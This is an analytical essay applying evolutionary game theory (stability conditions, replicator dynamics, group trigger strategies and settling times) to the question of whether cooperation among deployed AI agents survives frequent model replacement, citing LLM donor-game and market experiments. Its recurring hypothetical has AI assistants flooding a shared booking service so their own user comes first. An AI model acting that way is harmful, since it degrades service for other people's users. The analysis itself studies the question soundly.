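# Does evolutionarily stable cooperation among AI agents survive frequent model replacement?

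## Background: stable cooperation, mutation and deployed AI agents

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members repeatedly play a game with one another and in which more successful strategies spread. Its central concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, came into wide use after John Maynard Smith and George Price published a paper on animal conflict in 1973. The theory does not require genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), "evolution" here can often mean cultural evolution, a change of beliefs and norms over time.

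Much of the work concerns cooperation. A typical result is that a population of cooperators who respond to selfishness in the right way will resist a few selfish newcomers, because the newcomers earn less. Researchers usually assume that newcomers are rare and that the population settles down before the next ones arrive. Both assumptions may fail for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user, because developers often retrain and replace them.

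Suppose that thousands of AI assistants book tickets through one online service, which slows down once requests pass a limit. An assistant can hold back, or it can flood the service with requests so that its own user comes first. Over some months, restraint has become normal. Then a developer releases a new model version, and some of the assistants that move to it start flooding. Their users gain for a while, until other assistants respond and flooding no longer helps. Users then drift back to assistants that hold back. This recovery takes time, so if new versions keep arriving before it is complete, the population may never return to the state that theorists call stable, and restraint may not survive. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a similar case, in which an assistant makes many restaurant reservations and cancels most of them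 at the last minute.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and repeatedly

When only two assistants use the service, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each one cooperates (holds back) or defects (floods) without knowing what the other will do. The game has four payoffs: the reward R for mutual cooperation, the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector, and the punishment P for mutual defection, with T > R > P > S. Theorists usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Eriksson and Lindgren, fixes R at 1 and S at 0. The numbers below do the same, with illustrative values for T and P.

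| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 1.2 | P = 0.2 |

A player scores higher by defecting, whether the other cooperates (1.2 instead of 1) or defects (0.2 instead of 0). But if both defect, each scores 0.2 instead of the 1 they would each get if both cooperated.

Repetition can change this, but only if the players do not know when the game will end. If both know which round is last, they defect in it because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have none to lose in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round. Suppose instead that the game continues after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A player can use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. With w = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on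 average, and two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 10 each. An unconditional defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 1.2 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, for an average total of 3. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting whenever w exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.2 here.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 1.8, while the defectors earn 2 from each other, so universal defection is also stable. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) cites the folk theorem, which guarantees that long enough games have equilibria with every level of cooperation, provided that each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection.

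The booking service has far more than two users, which weakens the threat of retaliation that tit-for-tat relies on. In a group game, each of n players chooses to cooperate or defect, and each gains by defecting whatever the others do in that round. Say that ten assistants share the service and one floods it. Another assistant can retaliate only by flooding it too, which slows the eight that held back as much as it slows the offender. Those eight may then retaliate in turn. If everyone tolerates the offender instead, it keeps its advantage. Players in a group also have trouble keeping track of what all the others do, as *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?* (2011) notes. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, report that in models of the repeated group game, cooperation is unlikely above about ten members unless they are close kin, and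 virtually impossible at a hundred or a thousand with only reciprocity and kinship to support it. This prediction would not apply to a service that could block a single offender, because that would be a different game.

### What evolutionary stability means

To ask whether a cooperative population lasts is to ask what happens to a newcomer who plays differently. Write π(a | b) for what a player using strategy a earns against a player using strategy b. By Maynard Smith's definition, a strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two conditions holds:

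1. π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or
2. π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

While newcomers are rare, almost every encounter is with a resident, so the first condition compares the two strategies' payoffs against residents. If those payoffs are equal, the rare encounters with newcomers determine which strategy does better overall, so the second condition requires the resident strategy to have the higher payoff in them.

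The next table gives expected earnings over the ten-round game for always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate.

| Earnings of the row strategy | against always-defect | against tit-for-tat | against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Among these three strategies, always-defect is evolutionarily stable, because against it a defector earns 2, tit-for-tat earns 1.8 and always-cooperate earns 0. Tit-for-tat is stable against always-defect, since against tit-for-tat another tit-for-tat player earns 10 and a defector earns 3. It is not stable against always-cooperate, because two strategies that never defect first earn exactly the same in every pairing, so neither condition for stability can hold. Unconditional cooperators can therefore increase by chance in a tit-for-tat population, with no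 selection against them. Once they make up more than about 78 per cent of it, a rare defector earns more than the residents and defection spreads. In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) call this an indirect invasion, in which the spread of a harmless mutant allows a second mutant to invade that could not have done so alone.

Even always-defect is evolutionarily stable only because so few strategies have been considered. A strategy that defects first and then copies its partner behaves exactly like always-defect among defectors, so it can drift into the population. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every single fixed rule has this kind of weakness, so none is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. García and van Veelen add that infinitely many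 strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant does strictly better, but that each can be displaced by some sequence of mutants. They expect populations to cycle between cooperation and defection, and they found this in their simulations.

Whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable depends on the game and on the definition of stability. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, a fixed rule can be evolutionarily stable after all, according to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, provided that it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of behaviour. Software that times out and retries surely makes mistakes, so this exception may matter in practice. Kuhn (2019), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, lists four definitions. The loosest, Robert Axelrod's "collective stability", requires only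 that no newcomer earn more against a resident than residents earn against each other. Tit-for-tat meets that standard in the table. Anyone who claims that a cooperative arrangement is stable therefore needs to list the rival strategies it has to withstand. The arrangement may also be a mixture, with fixed shares of the population playing different strategies.

Equivalently, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it has an invasion barrier, which is the largest share of the population that can switch to a rival at once without the rival then spreading. The size of this barrier matters for replacement. In a population containing only tit-for-tat and always-defect, with the payoffs above, tit-for-tat earns more until defectors reach about 97 per cent. Always-defect therefore has a barrier of just under 3 per cent against tit-for-tat. Both strategies resist a single newcomer, but a modest batch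 of newcomers would overturn only always-defect.

### Selection, mutation and settling time

Maynard Smith's conditions do not mention time. For that, theorists write down a rule for how the shares of the strategies change. The most common rule is the replicator equation, which Eriksson and Lindgren use in this form:

x′ₗ = xₗ + δ (fₗ / f̄ − 1) xₗ

Here xₗ is the share of the population that uses strategy l, and x′ₗ is its share one step, or generation, later. The strategy's average earnings are fₗ, and f̄ is the average over the whole population. Through selection, a strategy that earns more than average gains share in proportion to its advantage and to the share it already has. The fraction of the population that selection renews each generation is δ, which Eriksson and Lindgren set to 0.1.

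In a population of 90 per cent tit-for-tat and 10 per cent always-defect, defectors earn 2.9 on average and the population as a whole about 8.55, so the defectors' share falls from 10 to about 9.3 per cent in one generation. As defectors become rarer, the decline approaches 7 per cent of their remaining share per generation, and the share halves about every ten generations. This half-life is the settling time, which measures how long the population takes to return to its stable state after a disturbance. If a tenth of users reconsidered their choice of assistant every week, the settling time would be roughly ten weeks. Two-player tit-for-tat recovers quickly, but Eriksson and Lindgren found that the return can be far slower in group games.

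The replicator equation also follows from imitation. In the rule the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each player looks at a randomly chosen other player and, if that player earned more, adopts that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players can copy only strategies that someone already uses, so under the equation alone a population containing only unconditional cooperators would cooperate forever, even in the one-shot dilemma.

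Mutation is any change of strategy that does not come from copying a more successful player, so it can introduce strategies that no one currently plays. In the model of Tkadlec and colleagues, for instance, a player who reconsiders its strategy picks a new one at random with probability u. Otherwise, it compares its earnings with another player's and decides whether to imitate that player.

### Why theorists assume that mutations are rare

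Mutation makes the mathematics much harder. A hundred players choosing among ten strategies can be divided in more than four trillion ways, and a full analysis has to follow movements among all of them. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that nearly all of this work is unnecessary when mutation is very rare. After each mutation, imitation normally returns the population to a state in which everyone plays the same strategy before the next mutation occurs, so the population is uniform almost all the time. The share of time it spends in each uniform state depends only on the chance that each kind of mutant appears and the chance that a single such mutant takes over, which for ten strategies can be combined in a ten-by-ten table.

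Tkadlec and colleagues give further reasons why the assumption is popular. Under it, there is an explicit formula for a mutant's chance of taking over, simulations run many orders of magnitude faster, and the results are easier to interpret because they often correspond closely to equilibria of the game. In large populations whose stable state is a mixture, the assumption similarly means that each mutation either dies out or leads to a new resident population before the next one occurs.

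These are reasons of convenience and don't show that mutations are rare. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experimental games in which people's estimated mutation rates are far too high for the approximation to hold.

The pattern of mutation can matter even when mutations are rare. In an example by Fudenberg and Imhof with ten players and three strategies, the second strategy prevails about 6 per cent of the time. When players using that strategy are made a hundred times less likely to mutate than the others, the figure rises to 87 per cent. With fifty players, the same change has little effect. Their theorem also assumes that mutants arrive one at a time, with the chance of two or more at once negligible compared with the chance of one. A model update that changes every assistant running on that model violates this assumption, even if updates are rare.

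### What evolves in a population of AI agents

Evolution by selection needs variation, inheritance, and a reason for some variants to spread more than others. Vallinder and Hughes argue that deployed language-model agents have all three. Agents vary because they run on different models and because people prompt them differently. They can inherit traits when someone copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or a prompt that worked well. Traits can also pass from an earlier model to its successor, or from one agent to another in conversation. Users and the organisations that build and deploy agents favour those that do their tasks more effectively, which creates selection.

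Deployed AI agents have no clear equivalent of a generation. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, new agents replace those with the fewest resources at a fixed generation boundary. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that this boundary could represent the moment when some users see their agents doing worse than others and switch, or when providers change the prompt or underlying model of an underperforming agent. They call the boundary highly idealised, since releases and users' decisions do not happen on the same day.

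Replacing a model is a mutation only if it changes how the agent cooperates. A new version that treats the booking service exactly as the old one did doesn't change the game. The effective mutation rate is therefore the replacement rate multiplied by the share of replacements that change how the agent cooperates.

Users also judge an assistant by much more than its conduct on one shared service. Suppose the ten-round game supplies only a tenth of what a user gets from an assistant, and all assistants are equal in the rest. A defector among tit-for-tat players then earns 93 where they earn 100, instead of 3 where they earn 10, and the settling time grows from about ten generations to about a hundred. Many users will also choose whatever is popular. Henrich and Boyd model people who tend to copy both the majority and the successful. Copying the majority protects whatever is already common,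 whether restraint or flooding. In their model, it can sustain cooperation without punishment only if it outweighs copying the successful, which they consider extremely unlikely because no new practice could then spread.

Learning within a single agent differs from selection by users. An assistant that starts flooding because it has noticed others doing so may only be following its existing strategy, as tit-for-tat does when it retaliates. An agent that rewrites its own rule from experience does change strategy, but not necessarily by copying another agent. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes imitation from processes in which individuals rely on introspection or their own aspirations. Without mutation, the imitation processes it studies eventually settle permanently in one state, while the introspective and aspiration-based ones keep moving between states. In a population of agents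 that learn in these latter ways, flooding could return without any new model version, and a settling time calculated from how often users switch would not show how soon.

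## Calculating the stable state and how long it takes to reach

The settling time is how long it takes to return to the stable state, so the calculation must start by finding that state. For pairs of players, one small table of earnings was enough to do this. Groups need more work because a conditional cooperator's behavior depends on who else happens to be in its group.

The standard model developed over three papers. Boyd and Richerson (1988) used it to ask whether reciprocity can evolve in sizable groups. Molander (1992), in *The Prevalence of Free Riding*, worked out which populations are evolutionarily stable. Eriksson and Lindgren (2005) then calculated how quickly a population returns to a stable state after a disturbance.

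### The game and its strategies

A player's payoff in one round depends on its own action and on how many of the n − 1 others cooperate. Call that number j. With R = 1 and S = 0 as before, Eriksson and Lindgren use these payoffs:

- cooperate: j / (n − 1)
- defect: [T j + P (n − 1 − j)] / (n − 1)

P lies between 0 and 1, and T between 1 and 2. A player would get the same averages from n − 1 separate Prisoner's Dilemmas if it had to take the same action in all of them. That restriction makes this a group game. Boyd and Richerson considered only payoffs with T − P = 1, which T = 1.2 and P = 0.2 satisfy. Molander allowed a wider range of payoffs.

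The players use trigger strategies, in which a player with strategy sₖ cooperates as long as at least k others do. An s₀ player cooperates unconditionally, and an sₙ player always defects, because a group never has n other members. In the first round, everyone except the sₙ players cooperates. Players who see too few cooperators then switch to defection, which may cause others to switch, until no one else switches.

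In a group of three, if two s₁ players meet a defector, each sees the other cooperating and continues, so the defector exploits them both indefinitely. If an s₁ and an s₂ player meet a defector, the s₂ player stops because it sees only one other cooperator. The s₁ player then sees no other cooperator and stops too, so all three get P. A demanding player can therefore punish a defector, but only by ending cooperation for the whole group.

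Eriksson and Lindgren assume that each game goes on forever, so the opening rounds do not affect average earnings. They offer a second reading, in which the group negotiates binding contracts and then plays a single round. This reading may be more natural for software agents that can commit to terms before they act.

Groups form at random from a very large population. Each strategy earns its average payoff over all the groups it might land in, and selection then renews a tenth of the population each generation according to the replicator equation. This fraction affects only the speed of change, so renewing a twentieth instead would double every half-life calculated below.

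### Why the stable state contains defectors

Suppose a population contains only the rules sₖ and sₙ, and one player must choose between them in a group where j of the others use sₖ.

- If j is less than k, nobody ends up cooperating whichever rule the player picks, and it earns P either way.
- If j is exactly k, the others need this player. By using sₖ it keeps them all cooperating and earns k/(n − 1). By using sₙ it brings everyone down to P.
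- If j is greater than k, the others cooperate regardless, and the player earns more by defecting.

Conditional cooperation thus does better than defection only in a group where the player's own choice is pivotal, and only if k/(n − 1) is more than P. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, proved a general result that covers this case. If the gains from switching, ignoring zeros, change sign exactly once as j increases, from positive to negative, then exactly one mixture of the two strategies is an equilibrium, and it is stable. Conditional cooperators spread when they are rare, because a player who meets enough of them to matter is usually pivotal. Once they are common, most groups have more cooperators than they need, so defectors do better.

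Several values of k can satisfy the condition at once. In a group of ten with P = 0.2, mixtures of defectors with any one of s₂ to s₈ would balance if no other strategy existed. Molander's result, as Eriksson and Lindgren state it, is that when P lies between (k − 1)/(n − 1) and k/(n − 1), for any k from 1 to n − 2, the only evolutionarily stable population is the mixture of sₖ and defectors (sₙ). Here sₖ is the least demanding kind of conditional cooperator that still earns more than P when just enough of its own kind are present. Less demanding kinds outcompete more demanding ones because a few of them can keep cooperation going in groups where the more demanding players would have stopped cooperating.

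In groups of four, for example, the stable mixture combines s₁ with s₄ when P is below 1/3, and s₂ with s₄ when P is between 1/3 and 2/3. No such mixture exists when P is above 2/3.

According to Molander, selection can also lead to fully cooperative populations. These can resist defectors, but they are not evolutionarily stable. In groups of three with T = 1.2 and P = 0.2, a lone defector in a population of s₂ players earns 0.2, while the s₂ players earn 1. But an s₁ player also earns 1, so s₁ can increase by chance. Once s₁ players make up more than about 89 per cent of the population, a defector earns more than 1 and spreads. Unconditional cooperators undermine tit-for-tat in the same way.

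For pairs there is no k between 1 and n − 2, so the stable mixture with defectors never arises, and only the fully cooperative kind of outcome remains. The mixture covers half the possible range of P in groups of three and eight ninths of it in groups of ten. Molander therefore found that two-player games differ in kind from games with three or more players, and he concluded that spontaneous cooperation in groups is less likely than much of the literature at the time suggested.

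Eriksson and Lindgren found that as group size n increases, the share of conditional cooperators in the mixture falls roughly as 1/n, and average earnings fall towards P, the amount a population of pure defectors would earn. Solving their equations for T = 1.2 and P = 0.2 gives the following results:

| Group size | Conditional cooperator in the stable mixture | Its share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
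| 3 | s₁ | 75% | 0.76 |
| 4 | s₁ | 36% | 0.41 |
| 5 | s₁ | 13% | 0.25 |
| 7 | s₂ | 27% | 0.31 |
| 10 | s₂ | 4% | 0.20 |

Earnings fall unevenly as groups grow. They recover a little between groups of five and groups of seven, where P = 0.2 crosses from one of Molander's intervals into the next and s₂ replaces s₁. By ten players, almost no earnings are left, because cooperation needs at least three s₂ players in the same group and fewer than one group in a hundred has that many. So a proof that a population of AI agents is in an evolutionarily stable state isn't much evidence of whether those agents cooperate.

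Other models of repeated group games show the same trend. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) reports that unconditional cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators can coexist in groups of up to four, although fewer starting populations reach this state as groups grow. The search found no such state for groups of five, and the paper proves that none can exist as group size goes to infinity.

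### Groups of three, worked in full

Groups of three are small enough to solve by hand. Let x be the share of s₁ in a population that otherwise contains only s₃. The table gives the payoff to each of the four strategies against every pair it can meet, with T = 1.2.

| Strategy | Meets two s₁ | Meets one s₁ and one s₃ | Meets two s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| s₁ | 1 | 0.5 | P |
| s₂ | 1 | P | P |
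| s₃ | 1.2 | P | P |
| Chance of meeting this pair | x² | 2x(1 − x) | (1 − x)² |

Weighting the payoffs by these chances gives average earnings of

f₁ = x + P(1 − x)² for s₁, and
f₃ = Tx² + P(1 − x²) for s₃.

The difference simplifies to

f₁ − f₃ = x [(1 − 2P) − (T − 2P)x].

The population is in balance when the bracket is zero, so the stable share of s₁ is

x* = (1 − 2P) / (T − 2P).

This lies between 0 and 1 only if P is below 1/2, as Molander's result requires. It is 0.75 at P = 0.2, 0.50 at P = 0.4 and 0.09 at P = 0.49. As the payoff from mutual defection rises, a pair of s₁ players who tolerate a defector gain less from doing so, and s₁ players become rarer.

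As P rises, cooperation falls faster than the share of s₁, because an s₁ player who finds no partner defects. At P = 0.2, about 70 per cent of actions are cooperative and everyone earns 0.76 on average. The share of cooperative actions drops to 38 per cent at P = 0.4 and to under 2 per cent at P = 0.49.

### How fast a disturbance fades

Now disturb the balance slightly. Suppose that a few s₁ players turn into defectors, so that x is a little below x*. In each generation x changes by

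δ x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₃) / f̄,

where δ is 0.1 and f̄ is the population's average earnings. Close to x* this change is proportional to the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks by a constant fraction r per generation:

r = δ x*(1 − x*)(1 − 2P) / f̄.

At P = 0.2, r is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.7625, or about 1.5 per cent. The half-life is ln(2)/r, or about 47 generations. It is about 83 generations at P = 0.4 and about 2,080 at P = 0.49. For comparison, defectors among tit-for-tat players in the two-player game had a half-life of about ten generations.

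These figures cover only disturbances between the two resident strategies. A new agent might instead play s₀ or s₂, and the population has not settled until selection has removed those players too. The payoff table shows their disadvantage. An s₂ player earns less than an s₁ player only when it meets one s₁ and one s₃, where it gets P instead of 0.5. This lowers its average payoff by x(1 − x)(1 − 2P), so selection removes s₂ players at the same rate r, and with the same half-life, as above.

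An s₀ player behaves like an s₁ player except when it meets two defectors. It then keeps cooperating and earns nothing, whereas an s₁ player would earn P. At P = 0.2, one pair in sixteen consists of two defectors, so the s₀ player loses 0.0125 on average, or 1.6 per cent of what residents earn. Selection replaces a tenth of the population each generation, so the share of s₀ shrinks by 0.16 per cent per generation. Its half-life is about 423 generations, nine times the half-life of a disturbance between s₁ and s₃.

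A population has settled only when its slowest disturbance has faded, so the longest half-life sets the settling time.

| P | Stable share of s₁ | Half-life, s₁–s₃ balance and s₂ | Half-life, s₀ | Settling time (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80% | 44 | 1,393 | 1,393 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 47 | 423 | 423 |
| 0.30 | 67% | 55 | 146 | 146 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 83 | 42 | 83 |
| 0.45 | 33% | 166 | 18 | 166 |
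| 0.49 | 9% | 2,079 | 8 | 2,079 |

For groups of three with T = 1.2, the settling time is shortest, about 67 generations, when P is roughly 0.37, and it rises on either side of that value. At low P, defectors are scarce and mutual defection is worth little, so unconditional cooperators are rarely at a disadvantage. At high P, unconditional cooperators disappear almost at once, and the balance between s₁ and s₃ takes the longest to settle.

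If a generation lasts a week, restraint on the booking service would have a settling time of eight years at P = 0.2 and forty years at P = 0.49. At P = 0.2 the stable state has a good deal of cooperation, and the lingering s₀ players barely reduce it at first because they act like s₁ players in most groups. They become a problem if more keep arriving before selection has removed the earlier ones. At P = 0.49 the stable state has almost no cooperation. A small batch of newcomers that raised cooperation would last as long as one that lowered it, so slow settling does not always hurt cooperators.

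### Why settling becomes so slow near some payoffs

In groups of three, selection weakens for two reasons as P approaches 1/2. A pivotal s₁ player gains 0.5 − P by cooperating, which approaches zero. The s₁ players also become rare, which makes pivotal groups rare too. Together, these effects make the settling time grow roughly as the inverse square of the distance between P and 1/2. At P = 0.499, it is about 176,000 generations.

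Eriksson and Lindgren show that this happens in groups of any size n above two. The rate of return to the stable state falls to zero as P approaches k/(n − 1), for every k from 1 to n − 2. Molander's intervals end at these values of P, and the least demanding conditional cooperator stops earning more than P there. Eriksson and Lindgren plot the time for groups of four, where it grows without limit as P approaches 1/3.

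Groups of three have one such point, groups of four have two, and groups of ten have eight, spaced a ninth apart. With more points in the same range, a payoff chosen without regard to them is more likely to be close to one of them.

Larger groups also contain more strategies that closely resemble a resident. In groups of four with T = 1.2 and P = 0.3, the stable mixture is 12 per cent s₁ and 88 per cent s₄. An s₃ player behaves like a defector there unless all three of the others are s₁, which happens about once in 570 groups. In those groups it cooperates and earns 1, where a defector would earn 1.2. Applying the selection rule to this tiny disadvantage gives a half-life of about 6,400 generations. P in this example is 90 per cent of the way to the dividing point at 1/3. In groups of three, the same relative position is P = 0.45, where the settling time is only 166 generations. At P = 0.2,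 however, groups of four settle faster than groups of three, in about 307 generations compared with 423.

In some cases, a rare strategy's decline has no fixed half-life. In groups of four with P = 0.5, for example, s₂ coexists with defectors, and a single s₁ player entering that population gets the same payoff as an s₂ player in every group. s₁ does worse only when two s₁ players meet two defectors, because they settle for 1/3 each, whereas s₂ players would give up and get 0.5. Such groups become less common as s₁ becomes rarer, so selection against it weakens. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, s₁ takes about 18,500 generations to fall to half a per cent, and twice as long to halve again. The mixture of s₂ and defectors is still evolutionarily stable, by the second of Maynard Smith's conditions.

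*State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), for instance, assumes that mutations are rare enough that a population never contains more than two strategies at a time. But if a mutant takes hundreds or thousands of generations to disappear, other mutants will probably arrive in the meantime, and the population will contain several strategies at once.

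Eriksson and Lindgren conclude that for some payoffs the assumption is unreasonable, even when each mutation is a very small disturbance, and that larger groups make the problem worse. In those cases, knowing which populations are evolutionarily stable is not enough to predict long-run behavior. When they added a steady flow of mutations to the model, they often found more cooperation than the stability analysis predicts. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports a similar result for two-player games, where studies at very low mutation rates had made cooperation look harder to achieve than it is in large populations with more mutation.

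Their argument does not apply to every payoff. In groups of three with P near 0.37, a population would have ample time to settle if a new kind of agent appeared only once in a thousand generations. Whether the assumption holds for deployed agents depends on how long a generation lasts and how often agents change their strategy, neither of which is specified in the model.

### What the model leaves out

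Eriksson and Lindgren name endless games as the main limitation of their study. In a game that ends, the opening rounds affect the total score, and a conditional cooperator loses out by cooperating at the start with players who turn out to be defectors. Peña and colleagues analyze a version of Boyd and Richerson's model with games of limited length. Below a critical number of rounds, universal defection is the only stable state. Above it, a mixture of reciprocators and defectors is also stable, but reciprocators can spread only once they exceed a minimum share.

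For groups of three with T = 1.2 and P = 0.2, the same calculation gives a stable s₁ share of 71 per cent instead of 75 if games last ten rounds on average, and s₁ dies out if it starts below about 4 per cent. The mixture exists only if games last at least about 3 rounds at P = 0.2, 15 rounds at P = 0.4 and 1,050 rounds at P = 0.49. So the settling time of 2,080 generations is relevant only to agents that stay in the same small group for more than a thousand rounds. Assistants on a booking service send plenty of requests, but they seldom share the service with the same two others for that long. Finite games also remove some of the perfect ties. In groups of four, for instance, an s₁ player cooperates for one round longer than an s₂ player before giving up, and this small loss of payoff would let selection remove it at a steady rate.

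The model also leaves out errors. Trigger players never return to cooperation, so in an endless game one accidental defection can permanently end cooperation in a group. The review *Reciprocity* cites models by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in groups of four even if players make mistakes only 2 per cent of the time. Strategies that can resume cooperation may cope better with errors. Chen and colleagues allowed such strategies and had players take the wrong action 1 per cent of the time. They still found that larger groups hinder cooperation when the synergy factor is large enough. The synergy factor is the number by which the group's contributions are multiplied before everyone shares them.

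Other ways of responding to a group can change the stable state itself. In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's negative conclusion premature. In his model, players gradually raise or lower their contribution in line with the group's average, and this change alone significantly alters the results. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) studied a strategy that no trigger rule can express. Players who use it match the others' contributions up to about half, then cut back their own as the others contribute more. Experiments have found this pattern in roughly a tenth of people.

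Otsubo and colleagues simulated 250 groups over 50,000 generations, with a public good that yields little until enough players contribute. Without the partial exploiters, defectors prevailed in groups of nine or more. With them, groups of 8 to 13 settled into a mixture of about 55 per cent partial exploiters and 24 per cent unconditional cooperators, which kept defectors out. In groups of 16, cooperation fell to about 5 per cent even with partial exploiters. Their public good works differently from the linear payoffs used here, so their numbers do not apply. But AI agents can follow far more complicated rules than "cooperate if at least k others do", and a stable state calculated from trigger strategies alone may not remain stable once agents adopt such a rule.

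Random grouping is another simplification. Eriksson and Lindgren point to earlier models in which players sit on a grid and play only with their neighbours. Cooperators in those models form clusters, meet each other more often than they would in random groups, and do much better. Assistants from one developer might cluster similarly if they mostly deal with each other. Eriksson and Lindgren expect varying group sizes to work against cooperation, because the conditional cooperator that suits one group size does not suit another.

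The equations also assume a population so large that chance averages out. A follow-up paper, *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics* (Eriksson and Lindgren, 2006), examined finite populations, where it does not. With a hundred agents and P = 0.49, the stable state would contain about nine s₁ players, and selection is so weak that chance could easily eliminate them long before the population settled.

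Finally, a half-life describes only small disturbances. It measures how quickly the last few stray agents disappear when the population is already close to its stable state. A release that switched a third of all assistants to flooding on the same day could put the population far from that state, where the strength of selection is different and may even move the population toward another state.

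## Measuring how fast selection acts on populations of language models

The settling times in Eriksson and Lindgren's model come from an equation. Several research groups have instead put language models through repeated rounds of selection and recorded how their behaviour changed. These groups replace different shares of the population at each step, so a generation differs between experiments. A more comparable unit is the turnover, which is complete when the total number of replaced or reselected agents equals the population size.

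Eriksson and Lindgren reselect a tenth of the population each generation, so ten generations make one turnover. When tit-for-tat players interact in pairs, a disturbance has a half-life of about one turnover. In groups of three, the settling time is about 42 turnovers when P is 0.2, 7 when P is 0.37, and 208 when P is 0.49.

### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round half the agents are donors, and each donor decides how many of its units to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. A donor sees what its partner gave the last time that partner was a donor, and what the recipient of that gift had given before.

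After 12 rounds the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own, and join the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes present this as an idealised model of developers releasing successive versions. Over ten generations, half the population is replaced nine times, which is equivalent to 4.5 full turnovers.

The game was run five times with each of three models from 2024, all since superseded by their developers. Average final holdings reached the thousands in some runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the hundreds in some with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but never rose much above 40 with GPT-4o. Full generosity by every agent would have produced 30,720.

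These totals exaggerate how much behaviour changed, because gifts compound over 12 rounds. Agents would finish with about 390 units on average if every donor gave half of its holdings, and about 5,400 if every donor gave 80 per cent. The average share donated changed more slowly. In the best run of each model, it rose by 4.35 per cent per generation with Claude and 1.23 per cent with Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent with GPT-4o.

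Runs of the same model also varied widely. Cooperation took hold in three of the five Claude runs, where first-generation donors gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average. It failed in the other two, where they gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial cooperation below which a population ends in mutual defection. In several Gemini runs, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed. It declined in all five GPT-4o runs.

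For pairs of tit-for-tat players, 4.5 turnovers would remove more than 95 per cent of a small disturbance. But the Claude runs were furthest apart in the later generations, and ten generations are too few to tell whether they were approaching different stable states or still moving. If there is a threshold, a small difference at the start decides where the population is heading, so no single settling time describes it.

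It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. New agents in the Claude run were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A population can become more generous in this way even if generous agents earn no more than others. Survivors were more generous than eliminated agents in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes note that separating selection from this other effect would require comparing new agents against a fixed background population.

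### Separating selection from biased rewriting

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* by adding a control without selection. Their agents do arithmetic rather than play a cooperation game, but the experiment gives the clearest measurement of how quickly selection can change the behaviour of language-model agents.

Each population has 20 agents, which all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model before any task). In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same problem with five-digit numbers. An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 for each answer. In one market, it pays a fine of 500 if the answer is wrong. In another, there is no fine for mistakes, but the agent pays one unit for every token (a short piece of text) it writes.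 Agents whose balance falls below zero leave the population. The model then writes a new prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the control, two randomly chosen agents leave each round, and the new prompts are variations on the prompts of randomly chosen agents.

| Condition (ten runs each) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Turnovers in 25 rounds |
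|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 0.9 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 2.5 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 2.5 |

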